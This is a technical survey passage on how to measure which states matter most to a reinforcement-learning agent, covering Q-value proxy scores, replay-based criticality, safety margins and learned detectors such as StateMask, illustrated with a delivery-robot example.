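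Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. They suspect that this made the summaries of their two less-trained Pac-Man agents less useful. They suggest combining the scores of several agents as one remedy. This should reduce random errors, but agents trained on the same recordings would probably miss the same important states.

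### The number of actions and the length of a step

Adding an action can change a state's score even if the agent never takes that action. Suppose the robot gets a fifth action that switches it off and ends the delivery, with a Q-value of 0 in every state. The difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in the corridor then rises from 0.4 to 10, the same as at the fork. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their score is sensitive to the set of actions, and that it may make little sense in tasks with many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one.

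Subtracting the second-highest Q-value from the highest has the opposite weakness. If the robot at the fork could also go through the correct door slowly, with a Q-value of 9.9, the score would fall from 10 to 0.1, even though choosing the correct door would matter just as much.

Scoring states is especially awkward for continuous actions such as steering, because there is no list of actions to compare. Huang and colleagues divided the range of their simulated car's steering action into 200 equal parts and computed a Q-value for each. With such a fine division, the second-best action is usually right beside the best one, so their Q-values are almost the same even in an emergency. The highest Q-value minus the average works better, but it depends on the range. If the designers allowed sharper turns, a random action would be more dangerous and every state would look more critical. Entropy can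 be computed for a continuous policy without dividing up the range, but it depends on the units and can be negative. A policy that steers evenly between −1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.69, and one that uses only a tenth of that range has an entropy of −1.6.

Short time steps make all the differences between action values smaller. In *Increasing the Action Gap*, Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second and a successful ride typically took 50,000 steps or more, so a single step contributed very little. The scores also leave out repeated mistakes. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) points out that the action gap is the value lost by failing to take the best action just once, not the value lost by following a worse policy.

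Bellemare and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can either eat cake, which is pleasant but may lead to a bad state, or abstain. Eating once and then abstaining lowers the expected return by a small amount ε. Eating whenever the cake is available lowers it by ε/(1 − γ/2), or about 2ε if the discount factor γ is 0.99. A proxy score measures only the smaller loss, so it can underestimate the effect of a fault that lasts for many steps, such as a jammed steering wheel.

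### Choosing a threshold

The scores don't determine which states count as critical, so the explainer has to set a threshold. If the designers doubled all the rewards, the differences between the robot's Q-values would double and the variance of those Q-values would quadruple, though the task would be the same. Torrey and Taylor found that the range of scores differed between their teacher agents, even in the same game.

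The training algorithm also affects the scores. Bellemare and colleagues changed the rule for updating Q-values so that bad actions got lower values while the best actions stayed the same. In the cake example, the gap grows from ε to about 2ε, although the best policy is still to abstain. Two agents can therefore behave identically but have different scores, so it is risky to apply one threshold to both.

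Huang and colleagues took the most critical 10% of states in a sample of 10,000 time steps. A percentage avoids the problem of units, but it would label a tenth of the states critical even if the robot had spent the whole day in empty corridors. If half of the states were dangerous, it would leave most of them out.

The penalty η in Jacq and colleagues' method is easier to interpret because it has the same unit as the reward. Setting it to 1 means the agent should choose its own action only if doing so is worth at least 1 more than leaving the choice to the default policy. Jacq and colleagues also derived a lower limit, below which the agent always takes control, and an upper limit, above which it never does, but someone still has to pick a value between them. In the grid world with the key, raising the penalty from 0.008 to 0.05 reduced the states in which the agent took control to the passages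 between rooms and the area around the treasure.

Any threshold also misses losses that build up slowly. In *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, Spielberg and Azaria (2022) point out that many states can each score below the threshold but have a high total criticality, so their algorithm adds up the scores along the way. In the robot's corridor, one random move lowers the expected return by only 2%. Fifty random moves in a longer corridor, each with the same 2% reduction, would lower it from 10 to about 3.6, which is about the same loss as from one random move at the ledge.

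### Does criticality belong to the state or to the agent?

Spielberg and Azaria's 2019 paper uses the Q-values of the best possible policy, so a state's criticality depends only on the task and is the same for a beginner and an expert. Torrey and Taylor, Amir and Amir, and Huang and colleagues use the values of a particular agent instead, partly because the best possible policy is usually unknown.

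Spielberg and Azaria moved away from their first definition in 2022. They describe a car on a straight road with no traffic. The state seems uncritical because the driver can speed up, slow down or steer a little without consequences, but a sharp turn could send the car into a wall, which might make the state critical. The difference between the highest and lowest action values would be large, while the variance might be low because most of the actions are harmless. Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it. A competent driver hardly ever swerves on an empty road, so the crash would barely count. They think this may be closer to people's idea of a critical state, and they accept that criticality would then depend on the policy and change as the agent learns.

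A serious drawback of the weighted variance is that a state appears less critical the better the agent is at avoiding disaster there. With the softmax probabilities from above, the delivery robot's weighted variance is about 0.020 in the corridor, 0.002 at the ledge and 0.014 at the fork, which makes the corridor the most critical place. The fatal move at the ledge and the wrong doors at the fork are so unlikely that they barely count, and the moves the robot often makes in the corridor differ slightly more in value than the three safe moves at the ledge. For a deterministic policy, the weighted variance is 0 in every state. The weighted variance is reasonable for finding where the agent's own choices make its results vary, but to find where a hardware fault or a wrong command from an operator would do the most damage, a measure has to count unlikely actions fully.

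Their other example is a basketball player with a chance to score three points. The position seems less critical for a novice, who will probably miss, than for a professional. This difference lies in the expected returns, so a score based on the agent's own Q-values would reflect it without any weighting. The same could happen at the fork. If the robot usually got lost after the correct door and completed only one delivery in ten, the Q-value of that door would be 1 instead of 10, and the highest minus average would drop from 7.5 to 0.75. The fork would look unimportant because the robot is bad at what comes next, and an engineer who inspected only the critical states might never discover that weakness.

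*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) similarly distinguishes bottlenecks from strategic states, both of which serve as intermediate goals. Bottlenecks, such as the doorways between rooms, depend only on the layout, and researchers find them by letting an agent wander at random. Strategic states depend on the policy, because they lie on many of the routes the agent is likely to take from one region to another. A doorway that the agent never uses may therefore be a bottleneck but not a strategic state.

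Huang and colleagues see a practical use for scores that depend on the agent. If a self-driving car's policy does not treat stopping at a red light as critical, a person who notices this learns something about the car that a score based on the best possible policy would not show. They leave open whether people should trust a policy that performs well but has the wrong critical states. They guess that people should not, because such a policy will probably fail in situations outside its training.

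## Measuring criticality by replacing actions and replaying the episode

A proxy score is only as accurate as the agent's own estimates. With a simulator, an engineer can test a state such as the ledge directly by putting the robot there, replacing its next move with a random one, letting it carry on as usual, and measuring how much reward it loses on average. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of criticality on this test and uses it to calibrate proxy scores.

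### True criticality

They define true criticality as the expected loss of return when the agent takes n random actions in a row, starting at time step t:

c(t, n) = E[G if the agent follows its policy] − E[G if it takes n random actions, then follows its policy]

G is the discounted return from step t onward. The agent picks each random action uniformly from all the available ones, so it sometimes picks the one its policy would have chosen. Criticality has the same unit as the reward. In Pong, a table tennis game in which each point won or lost changes the reward by 1, a criticality of 0.5 means that the random actions lower the discounted return by half a point on average.

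For a single random action, this definition leads back to one of the proxy scores. Suppose the agent's Q-values are exact and it always picks the action with the highest one. If it follows its policy, its expected return is max Q(s, a). If it takes one random action first, it takes each action with probability 1/|A|, so its expected return is the average Q-value. The difference is

c(t, 1) = max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a)

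which is Huang and colleagues' score. The robot's true criticality for one random move is therefore 0.2 in the corridor, 6.3 at the ledge and 7.5 at the fork.

With more than one random action, the result also depends on where the actions lead, which the Q-values of a single state don't show. Suppose the best move in the corridor takes the robot straight to the fork, while the other three leave it in the corridor. If the robot makes two random moves, it has a one in four chance of making the second at the fork, where a random move lowers the expected return by 7.5. The criticality of the corridor is then about 2.2 for two random moves, compared with 0.2 for one.

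Grushin and colleagues considered several other definitions, including one that replaces the agent's action with the one its policy ranks worst. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a two-page forerunner, explains that they chose random actions because a flawed policy may rank the actions wrongly. For example, the robot that learned from recordings without falls ranks the fatal move highest at the ledge, so the move it ranks worst there would be harmless.

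They rejected the variance of the outcomes because it can rank states in the wrong order. In their example, an agent has 21 actions. If the chosen action earns 100 and the other 20 earn −100, a random action lowers the reward by about 190 on average, and the variance is about 1,814. If the rewards range from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, a random action lowers the reward by only 100 on average, but the variance is about 3,667.

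### Estimating it by replay

An exact calculation is rarely possible. A robot with four moves has more than four billion possible sequences of 16 moves. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a sample:

1. Run the episode to time step t and save the state of the simulator.
2. Let the agent follow its policy for h more steps, and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Load the saved state, take n random actions, let the agent follow its policy for the rest of the h steps, and add up the discounted rewards again.
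4. Repeat step 3 many times, and subtract the average from the result of step 2.

The simulator must be able to return to the same state repeatedly. If it can't save its state, researchers can restart the episode and repeat the recorded actions, but only if the same actions always have the same results. If it can save its state but its results vary, they also have to repeat step 2 and average the results. The method doesn't work without either saved states or repeatable results, which rules out most physical robots. Grushin and colleagues leave open how well results from a simulator carry over to the real world.

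Stopping after h steps causes a horizon error because it leaves out later rewards. If the random actions change the rewards by a similar amount at every later step, the missing share of the loss is γʰ. With γ at 0.99, the researchers needed 459 steps to keep this share below 1%. But the assumption fails in tasks with a single reward at the end. If the robot were 600 steps from the customer's door when it reached the fork, every run would stop before the delivery, and the fork's measured criticality would be 0. The absolute error would be tiny, because discounting would reduce the delivery's reward to less than 0.25% of its original value, but every choice early in a long episode would look equally harmless.

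There is also a sampling error, because the random actions differ from run to run. With N runs, the researchers estimate it as

t × (standard deviation of the losses) / √N

where t is a constant from Student's t-distribution, close to 1.96 for large samples and 95% confidence. They do at least ten runs and stop once the error is at most 0.2. For the robot, with one random move, ten runs would normally be enough in the corridor, but the fork would take about 1,800 runs and the ledge about 11,200. The states where a mistake costs most are therefore the most expensive to measure.

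This stopping rule can also fail badly. About 6% of the time, ten random moves at the ledge all avoid the stairs. The ten losses are then almost identical, so the estimated error is tiny, and the procedure stops and rates the ledge as safe. With a minimum of 30 runs, this would happen about once in 5,600 attempts.

### When the agent is already making the mistake

True criticality compares random actions with the agent's own, so it works as intended only if the agent's own actions are good. Suppose the robot always chooses a wrong door at the fork. Its expected return is then 0, while a random move has a one in four chance of completing the delivery, for an average return of 2.5. The true criticality is 0 − 2.5 = −2.5, lower than in the empty corridor. If an engineer ranked states by true criticality to find the robot's worst failures, the fork would be at the bottom of the list.

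Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Comparing random actions with the best possible policy would solve it, because the fork would then score 7.5 whichever door the robot chose, but the best policy is usually unknown.

A proxy score may still be high in such a state. Suppose the robot's learned Q-values at the fork are 9 for a wrong door, 3 for the correct one and 0 for the other two. The robot chooses the wrong door, but the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values is 9, so it has learned that the choice of door matters. Grushin and colleagues expect this to be common. They think an agent usually makes a fatal mistake because the same action worked in similar situations, and that if the choice mattered in those situations, the proxy score will tend to be high here too.

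### From a proxy score to a safety margin

Replay is too slow to use while an agent is acting. Grushin and colleagues therefore measure the true criticality of many states in advance and record how it relates to a proxy score. They report the result as a safety margin, the number of random actions in a row that the agent can tolerate. The user chooses a tolerance ζ (zeta), the largest acceptable loss of return, and the margin is

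s(t, ζ) = the largest n for which c(t, n′) ≤ ζ for every n′ from 0 to n

If one random action reduces the return by more than ζ, the margin is 0. For example, with a tolerance of 7, the robot's margin is 0 at the fork but at least 1 at the ledge.

To collect the data, the researchers run an episode, compute the proxy score at every time step and pick one step for replay. They measure that step's true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions and pair each result with the proxy score. They then repeat the process with a new episode. In half of the episodes they pick the step at random, which can reveal states with a low proxy score but high true criticality. Earlier tests of criticality metrics couldn't reveal such states because they changed actions only at the highest-scoring steps. Most steps have a low proxy score, so in the other half of the episodes the researchers pick the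 step whose score is furthest from the scores they already have.

Next, they drop the 5% of samples with the highest proxy scores, which are too sparse to be reliable, and smooth the rest with a kernel density estimate. This replaces each sample with a small bell curve and adds the curves together, so the estimate at each proxy score also uses samples with similar scores. The researchers get an estimated distribution of true criticality for each proxy score and each n, and take its 95th percentile, the value that true criticality should stay below 95% of the time. Where this value falls as the proxy score rises, they keep it at its previous level, so that a higher score never produces a larger margin.

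The percentiles form a lookup table. These are invented numbers for two proxy scores:

| Random actions in a row | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the loss at proxy score 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 95th percentile of the loss at proxy score 6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

With a tolerance of 1, the safety margin at a proxy score of 2 is four random actions, because the limit is 0.8 for four random actions and 1.6 for eight. At a proxy score of 6, the margin is two. Lowering the tolerance to 0.5 reduces these margins to two and zero. A program can monitor the agent using only the agent's current proxy score and the table.

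This procedure can use even a poor proxy score. If some low-scoring states are dangerous, they raise the 95th percentile and the margins shrink. But many safe states then get small margins too, and a very poor proxy would make the table useless. High-scoring states that are not really critical matter less, because they barely affect the 95th percentile.

Testing only some values of n can also cause errors. If the agent can tolerate three random actions but not four, the table will give a margin of 2, which is merely cautious. But if three random actions do more harm than the tolerance allows and four do less, the table may give a margin of 4 when the correct answer is 2. Grushin and colleagues found something similar in Pong, where 32 random actions often did their agent less harm than 16. The random actions could leave the agent "confused" for a while, so that it lost a second point after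 they had ended, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

### Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues tested the method on Pong and on Beamrider, a game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. In each game they trained one agent with APE-X, which is based on DQN, and one with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. The proxy score was the highest Q-value minus the lowest for APE-X, and the highest action log-probability minus the lowest for A3C. They collected 1,000 samples for each of the four combinations of game and algorithm. Collecting the samples took about a week on one desktop computer with a graphics card, and computing the tables took seconds.

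For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action usually had little effect unless the proxy score was above 5, but sixteen random actions caused a noticeable loss even at a score of 1. The results were less orderly in Pong, where the A3C agent won almost every point and its proxy score underestimated the importance of states scoring between 4 and 8.

The researchers checked the 95% limits for all four agents and all six values of n. They computed the limits from 800 samples (760 after dropping the highest scores) and tested them on the other 200. The limits held for 93% to 100% of the test samples, and for at least 95% in 18 of the 24 cases. So, on average, the tables were about as reliable as intended for states from the same games and agents.

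Coverage at some proxy scores may be below the average. The researchers roughly estimate that only 35 to 51 samples effectively contribute to the limit at a given proxy score, and that the real coverage there could fall short by 8 to 10 percentage points. They consider this estimate unreliable and trust the direct test more. Even with a perfect 95% limit, the loss may exceed the tolerance in one state in twenty, which could be 50 steps in an episode of 1,000. The table also doesn't cover the very highest proxy scores, because the researchers removed those samples.

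### Margins shortly before a loss

Grushin and colleagues also checked whether the margins shrink before the agent loses its ship. They computed the average margins at one, two and four time steps before the loss in 100 episodes of Beamrider, and compared them with the average over all time steps:

| Agent | Tolerance | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
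| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |

The A3C agent's margins were already far below average four steps before a loss, while the APE-X agent's margins gave warning only in the last step or two. Both agents' own actions led to their losses, so true criticality was probably low at the time. The margins shrank anyway, as the researchers had predicted, because they come from the proxy score.

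In 47% of the A3C agent's ship losses, the proxy score just before the loss was among the top 5% of all scores. For APE-X, the figure was 22%. If the scores were unrelated to losses, both figures would be about 5%. Grushin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that supervising 5% of the A3C agent's decisions could prevent about half of its losses.

The experiment doesn't test this, because no human intervened. A supervisor alerted one step before a loss would have almost no time to react, and the ship may already be impossible to save. The high scores show where a supervisor might look first, but alerting on even 5% of the steps in a 2,000-step episode would produce 100 alerts. The researchers list user studies as future work.

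### Agents built on language models

Some newer agents use a language model to search the web, write programs or call other software, and their actions are pieces of text. A uniformly random string would be gibberish and ruin almost any step, so researchers would learn very little from true criticality in its original form. Instead, they usually replace an action with another that the same agent might have taken.

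*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final rewards after different actions in that state. It studies agents that answer questions by searching the web. Several actions are drawn from the agent's policy in the same state, and the agent finishes the task after each one, always choosing the most likely text from then on. In more than half of 294 states from 70 tasks, the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome. About 10% of the states had a standard deviation above 0.4 (the maximum is 0.5 for a reward between 0 and 1). Choosing search terms or a page to open mattered more than summarising a page or writing the answer.

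For the delivery robot, this measure is the square root of Spielberg and Azaria's weighted variance. With softmax probabilities at a temperature of 1, it is about 0.14 in the corridor, 0.05 at the ledge and 0.12 at the fork. It therefore has the same drawback, because it shows whether the agent's own variation matters but not how much damage an unlikely action would do.

On the other hand, the standard deviation can reveal some mistakes that true criticality misses. Suppose the robot chooses the correct door only one time in ten. Its expected return at the fork is 1, so its true criticality there is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The standard deviation is 3, far higher than in the corridor. But if the robot never chooses the correct door, its return is always 0, so the standard deviation is also 0.

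Shen, Zhang and colleagues also needed a proxy for criticality that takes little compute, and they chose high entropy. Huang and colleagues look for low entropy, because their agents had learned to act randomly where the choice didn't matter. A search agent, however, may spread its probability over several actions because it can't tell which will work. The more critical states in the search tasks did have higher entropy, with an effect size equivalent to a high-criticality state having higher entropy than a low-criticality one in about 71% of comparisons. Part of this relationship follows from the definition of criticality, because an agent that always takes the same action in a state has no entropy and no variation in reward.

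*CARL* uses criticality to train agents, not to explain them, and updates the model only on actions from states that look critical. In one comparison, the trained agent averaged 59.2 on seven sets of questions, against 57.4 for GRPO, a common algorithm that gives every action in an episode equal credit. *CARL* also used 72% fewer actions for the updates. In a setting with shorter episodes, choosing the states at random instead of by entropy lowered the score from 58.4 to 56.2. This is indirect evidence that the states chosen by entropy are worth training on, but the experiment did not test whether they help a person understand the agent.

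### Separating the action from later luck

The rewards that follow an action can vary for reasons unrelated to it. Suppose a door further down the robot's corridor is locked half the time. Deliveries will succeed or fail at random whichever way the robot moves now, so a simple standard deviation of the returns would make the corridor look critical. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes the same problem in language-model agents, where redrawing one action also redraws every random step after it. *CARL* reduces this problem by making the agent's later actions deterministic, but the agent then behaves differently than it normally would.

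Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, separate the two sources of variation. For a reward z in a situation x, where a is the action and Q(x, a) is the average reward after that action,

Var(z) = Var over actions of Q(x, a) + average over actions of Var(z | a)

The first term on the right is the variation due to the choice of action, and the second is the variation due to later luck. To estimate them, the researchers draw several actions in the same situation, then hold each action fixed and run many continuations from it. In one group of runs, the agent gave a clean refusal every time, yet the reward varied between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.477, and this variation gave no useful information about the choice of action.

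They call a state critical if it meets three conditions. The reward they measure must capture the action's effect on success in the task, some action must be better on average than what a reference policy does, and the average reward must differ between the actions the agent actually takes. The second condition matters for training because there is no point in practising a choice the agent already gets right. It would be a strange requirement for an explanation, since a driver's decision to brake at a red light is critical even if the driver always brakes.

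Chen and colleagues tested their method on tasks in which the agent at first lacks a software function it needs, or a piece of information such as a required argument. In each kind of task, they measured the variation due to the action at two moments, before and after the missing item arrived, and then trained separate copies of the model on each moment:

| Missing item | Moment of training | Variation due to the action | Accuracy before and after training |
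|---|---|---|---|
| Function | After it arrived | 0.0267 | 14% → 28.3% |
| Function | Before it arrived | 0.0103 | 14% → 9.5% |
| Information | Before it arrived | 0.0361 | 43.5% → 47.3% |
| Information | After it arrived | 0.0000 | 43.5% → 44.5% |

In both kinds of task, training helped more at the moment with the higher variation. The comparison covers only two choices with one model, and the researchers describe the smaller improvement as directional. But they tested the scores by making a prediction before training and then checking it, which few studies do.

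### Counting worst actions

A safety margin counts random actions. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *APPRENTICE*, count deliberately bad ones. They train agents to play browser games from screenshots, and for each game they wrote a simple expert program that can read the game's internal state. At a given step, they define the worst action as the reverse of the expert's, such as not pressing a key when the expert would press it. They simulate this action for n steps in a row and then let the expert take over. The slack σ is the largest n, up to a fixed limit, after which the expert can still keep the game going. The criticality is

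c = 1 / (1 + σ)

so it is 1 if a single bad action is fatal and 0.2 if the player can survive four. States that are already lost get a criticality of 0.

The expert's ability determines the result, so a state where the agent usually fails can still have the highest criticality. Here is how the measures compare for the delivery robot, with the limit on the slack set to 9:

| Measure | Corridor | Ledge | Fork | Fork, if the robot is right 1 time in 10 | Fork, if it is never right |
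|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True criticality, one random action | 0.2 | 6.3 | 7.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Standard deviation under the robot's own policy | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 3 | 0 |
| Criticality from the slack | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The first three columns assume that the robot always takes its best move for true criticality, and use its softmax probabilities for the standard deviation.)

Slack requires an expert program as well as a simulator. It measures only survival, so it would not distinguish a wasted hour from a wasted second. It also gives the ledge and the fork the same score, although a random move is more likely to cause a failure at the fork.

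Zhou and colleagues also use criticality in training, giving critical steps more weight. Without this weighting, the agent's success rate fell from 57.8% to 40.6%. This supports using the measure to guide what an agent should practise, but they did not compare it with random actions or a proxy score, so another measure of criticality might have worked just as well.

### Finding the step that lost a failed episode

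True criticality is about what could go wrong. After a failure, an engineer usually wants to know which of the agent's own actions caused it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure this for agents that fix software. They return an agent to different steps of a failed run, let it continue many times from each one, and count how often it succeeds. If V is the probability of success, the loss at step t is

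Δ = V(before step t) − V(after step t)

In a failed run, these losses add up to the agent's initial probability of success. If that probability was 0.6 and one step has a loss of 0.45, that step accounts for three quarters of the failure.

Unlike true criticality, this measure depends on the action the agent actually took, so it can reveal the agent's own mistakes. A robot that chooses the correct door nine times in ten has a 90% chance of success at the fork, and that chance drops to zero when it chooses a wrong door. But a robot that always chooses a wrong door has no chance of success even before it chooses, so the loss is zero. Because the measure can detect unusual mistakes but not habitual ones, Shen, Tang and colleagues set aside tasks that the agent almost never solves.

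Their results suggest that language models are unreliable at explaining a failure from the record of the run. Four models looked for the first mistake in 47 failed runs. They named a step in 162 answers and found no mistake in the rest. Only 7 of the 162 answers named the step with the largest loss, and for 66% of them, the agent's measured chance of success didn't drop at the marked step. Small drops could have gone unnoticed, because most estimates on either side of a marked step came from as few as 16 continuations, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result. Restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measurements raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a step marked by a model did not help.

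Replay took a lot of computation even here, with an average of 331 continuations per run. The researchers also had to rebuild the exact state of the computer at each step by repeating the agent's commands, which worked for only 70 of the 94 runs they tried.

### How repeatable is replay?

Replay gives an estimate of criticality that may change when the runs are repeated. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested this with a language-model agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulator. At each of 172 steps, Zhang compared the agent's action with four alternatives, running 16 continuations for each of the five actions, and then repeated the experiment with new random numbers, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

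The sizes of the effects agreed fairly well between the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.736. The ranking of the steps agreed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.330, probably in part because a few large effects dominate the correlation of the sizes, while many steps have effects so small that chance decides their order. Increasing the number of continuations from 1 to 16 raised the correlation of the sizes from 0.236 to 0.736, but the rank correlation only from 0.236 to 0.330. Steps within the same episode were easier to compare, with 103 of the 150 untied pairs in the same order both times. An engineer could therefore reasonably use replay to look for a few decisive steps, but whether a step ranks 40th or 80th means little.

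In some tasks, even the decisive steps may be hard to find. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) replayed agents that search a program's files for the source of a problem. At some steps, the agent took the same action every time, so the researchers had to force a different one. They concluded that the effects of single steps were too weak to locate with feasible resources, and that the uncertainty about success depended mainly on the task rather than on particular steps.

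*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce the number of replays needed by having a language model review what happened after an action. The method estimates the action's effect from the change in the agent's action probabilities after the agent receives this feedback. It needed about 100 times fewer sampled episodes than ordinary replay, but this was in a very simple task where the agent walks along a line to fetch a key and open a door.

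The method in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) predicts the effect of every action, which takes little compute, and also replays a random selection of actions. For each replayed action, it divides the prediction error by the probability of selection and adds the result to the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0.2, the real effect is 0.6, and one action in four gets a replay. The estimate stays at 0.2 three times out of four and becomes 0.2 + 0.4/0.25 = 1.8 one time in four, so it averages to the correct value of 0.6. Any single estimate may be far off, which is acceptable when training on thousands of actions but not when explaining one decision to the robot's operator.

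## Learning a model that finds the decisive steps

Replay can take thousands of runs to score each state. The alternative is to train a second model once and use it to score every step of later episodes. Saulières separates methods that learn such a model in advance from those that use the environment's own functions. Some models predict the return from a recording and show which steps the prediction relied on. Others learn where the agent can act at random without losing reward, and training them requires a simulator.

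### Predicting the return from recorded episodes

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, trained a model to predict the outcome of an episode from its states and actions. They designed it for explainers who have recordings but no access to the agent's network or Q-values. It works in three stages:

1. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, turns each step into a short list of numbers that also reflects the steps before it.
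2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, turns each list into a single value fₜ. It takes into account how similar the steps are and how similar the whole episodes are.
3. A linear formula predicts the return y from these values:

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

The weight wₜ gives the importance of step t. For games that end in a win or a loss, a similar formula gives the probability of each outcome.

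The standard version uses the same weights for every episode, so step 40 is equally important on every trip, even if the delivery robot reaches the fork at step 40 on one trip and step 55 on another. To find the important steps in a particular episode, Guo and colleagues suggest looking for those that the Gaussian process relates closely to the generally important ones. Alternatively, a small network can compute separate weights for each episode. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, using separate weights made the predictions slightly less accurate in two of three games.

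The standard version predicted the winner correctly in more than 99% of test episodes in all three games, after training on 21,500 to 31,900 recordings per game. But a step can predict the outcome without having decided it. If the robot is standing behind a wrong door, the delivery has certainly failed, but the mistake happened one step earlier. Training a model only to predict the outcome does not reward it for singling out the step with the mistake. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball, but the decisive error may have come earlier, when the agent moved out of position.

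### Finding critical frames in a video

Recordings of people or robots often show what happened without listing the actions. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, introduced the Deep State Identifier, which needs only the frames of each video and the return. One network, G, predicts the return. A second network, the detector, gives each frame a score mₜ between 0 and 1, and its training minimises

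λ₁ · error of G(m ∘ s) + λ₂ · Σ mₜ − λ₃ · error of G((1 − m) ∘ s)

Here s is the sequence of frames, m ∘ s is the same sequence with each frame multiplied by its score, and the λs are fixed weights. The first term makes the detector keep the frames that G needs to predict the return. The sum of the scores keeps the number of selected frames small, and the last term rewards the detector if G predicts badly from the remaining frames. The researchers train both networks in alternation, after which the detector works on its own.

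They compared the detector with human labels in a grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The labelled states were those just before the agent picked up the key or opened a door. The detector's F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and misses, was 80%, or 76% without the term that limits the number of frames. The detector also took context into account, scoring states next to an ordinary door 81 out of 100 if the agent was carrying the key and 67 if it wasn't.

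These labels reflect what people expect to matter. Liu and colleagues tested the scores more directly by disturbing a Pong agent's actions in the 30 highest-scoring states, which lowered its win rate by 78 percentage points, compared with 65 for EDGE. The scores did not carry over well to other agents. When a detector trained on one agent was applied to agents trained from different random starting points, the drop was only 31 points, about half the 63-point drop from disturbing 30 randomly chosen states. With a detector trained on recordings of several agents, the drop was 85 points. An old detector may therefore not work on a retrained agent.

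Like EDGE, the detector looks for frames that predict the return, and a frame of the delivered parcel would predict it perfectly. G also has to predict from partly blanked-out videos, although it is trained only on complete ones.

### Learning where random actions do no harm

True criticality measures the loss from random actions one state at a time. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, instead trained a network on many episodes in which random actions occur at various steps. This mask network receives the current state and outputs the probability of "masking" it, which means replacing the agent's action with a random one. It learns to mask as often as possible while keeping the return the same. The importance of a state is the probability that the network leaves the agent's action alone:

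importance(s) = 1 − P(mask | s)

For example, if the mask network output 0.95 in the robot's corridor and 0.05 at the fork, the corridor's importance would be 0.05 and the fork's would be 0.95. The agent doesn't change while the mask network is trained. The method needs a simulator and the agent's action in each state, but no Q-values.

The goal is to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

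where η is the expected return over a whole episode. Pursuing this goal directly can make training swing back and forth, because an update that raises the masked agent's return may overshoot, and the next one then has to lower it. Suppose the original agent's return is 10 and the masked agent's is 7. Any new value between 7 and 13 is at least as close to 10 as 7 is. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise the masked agent's return, but only up to this upper limit:

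maximise L, subject to

- L ≤ 2η₀ − η_old − δ
- average masking probability ≥ c
- average change in the masking probabilities ≤ δ

L is the estimated return with the updated mask, η_old is the return with the current mask, and η₀ is the original agent's return. Without the minimum c, a network that never masked anything would be a perfect solution. The small number δ keeps each update conservative.

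The training loop is as follows:

1. Run the original agent for 500 episodes and average the returns to estimate η₀.
2. Run the agent with the current mask network, which decides at random, according to its probabilities, whether to mask each step. Record the states, decisions and rewards.
3. Estimate how much better or worse each decision turned out than the mask network's average decision in that state.
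4. Update the mask network with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm that limits the size of each update. Include a bonus, with weight w, for masking.
5. Adjust a multiplier λ, which rises when L is above its upper limit and falls when L is below it. While λ is less than 1, the updates in step 4 raise the masked agent's return, and while it is greater than 1, they lower it.
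6. Return to step 2.

The researchers tested StateMask on ten games, from balancing a pole on a cart to the strategy game StarCraft II. The masked agent's return differed from the original agent's by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most, in the card game DouDizhu. However, a small difference is weak evidence for the importance scores, because a network that never masks would produce a difference of exactly 0. The researchers set the bonus weight w to 0 in five of the games, including the pole-balancing game, where the difference was 0.00%.

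Matching the total return can also fail because good and bad steps can cancel out, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot usually chooses badly at one junction, where a random move would raise its return by 2, and chooses well at another, where a random move would lower it by 2. Masking both leaves the return unchanged, so the network could rate both junctions as unimportant. The researchers leave a remedy to future work.

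### A bonus instead of constraints

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplified the training by assuming that a random action is never better on average than following the policy:

average of Q(s, a) over random actions ≤ V(s), for every state s

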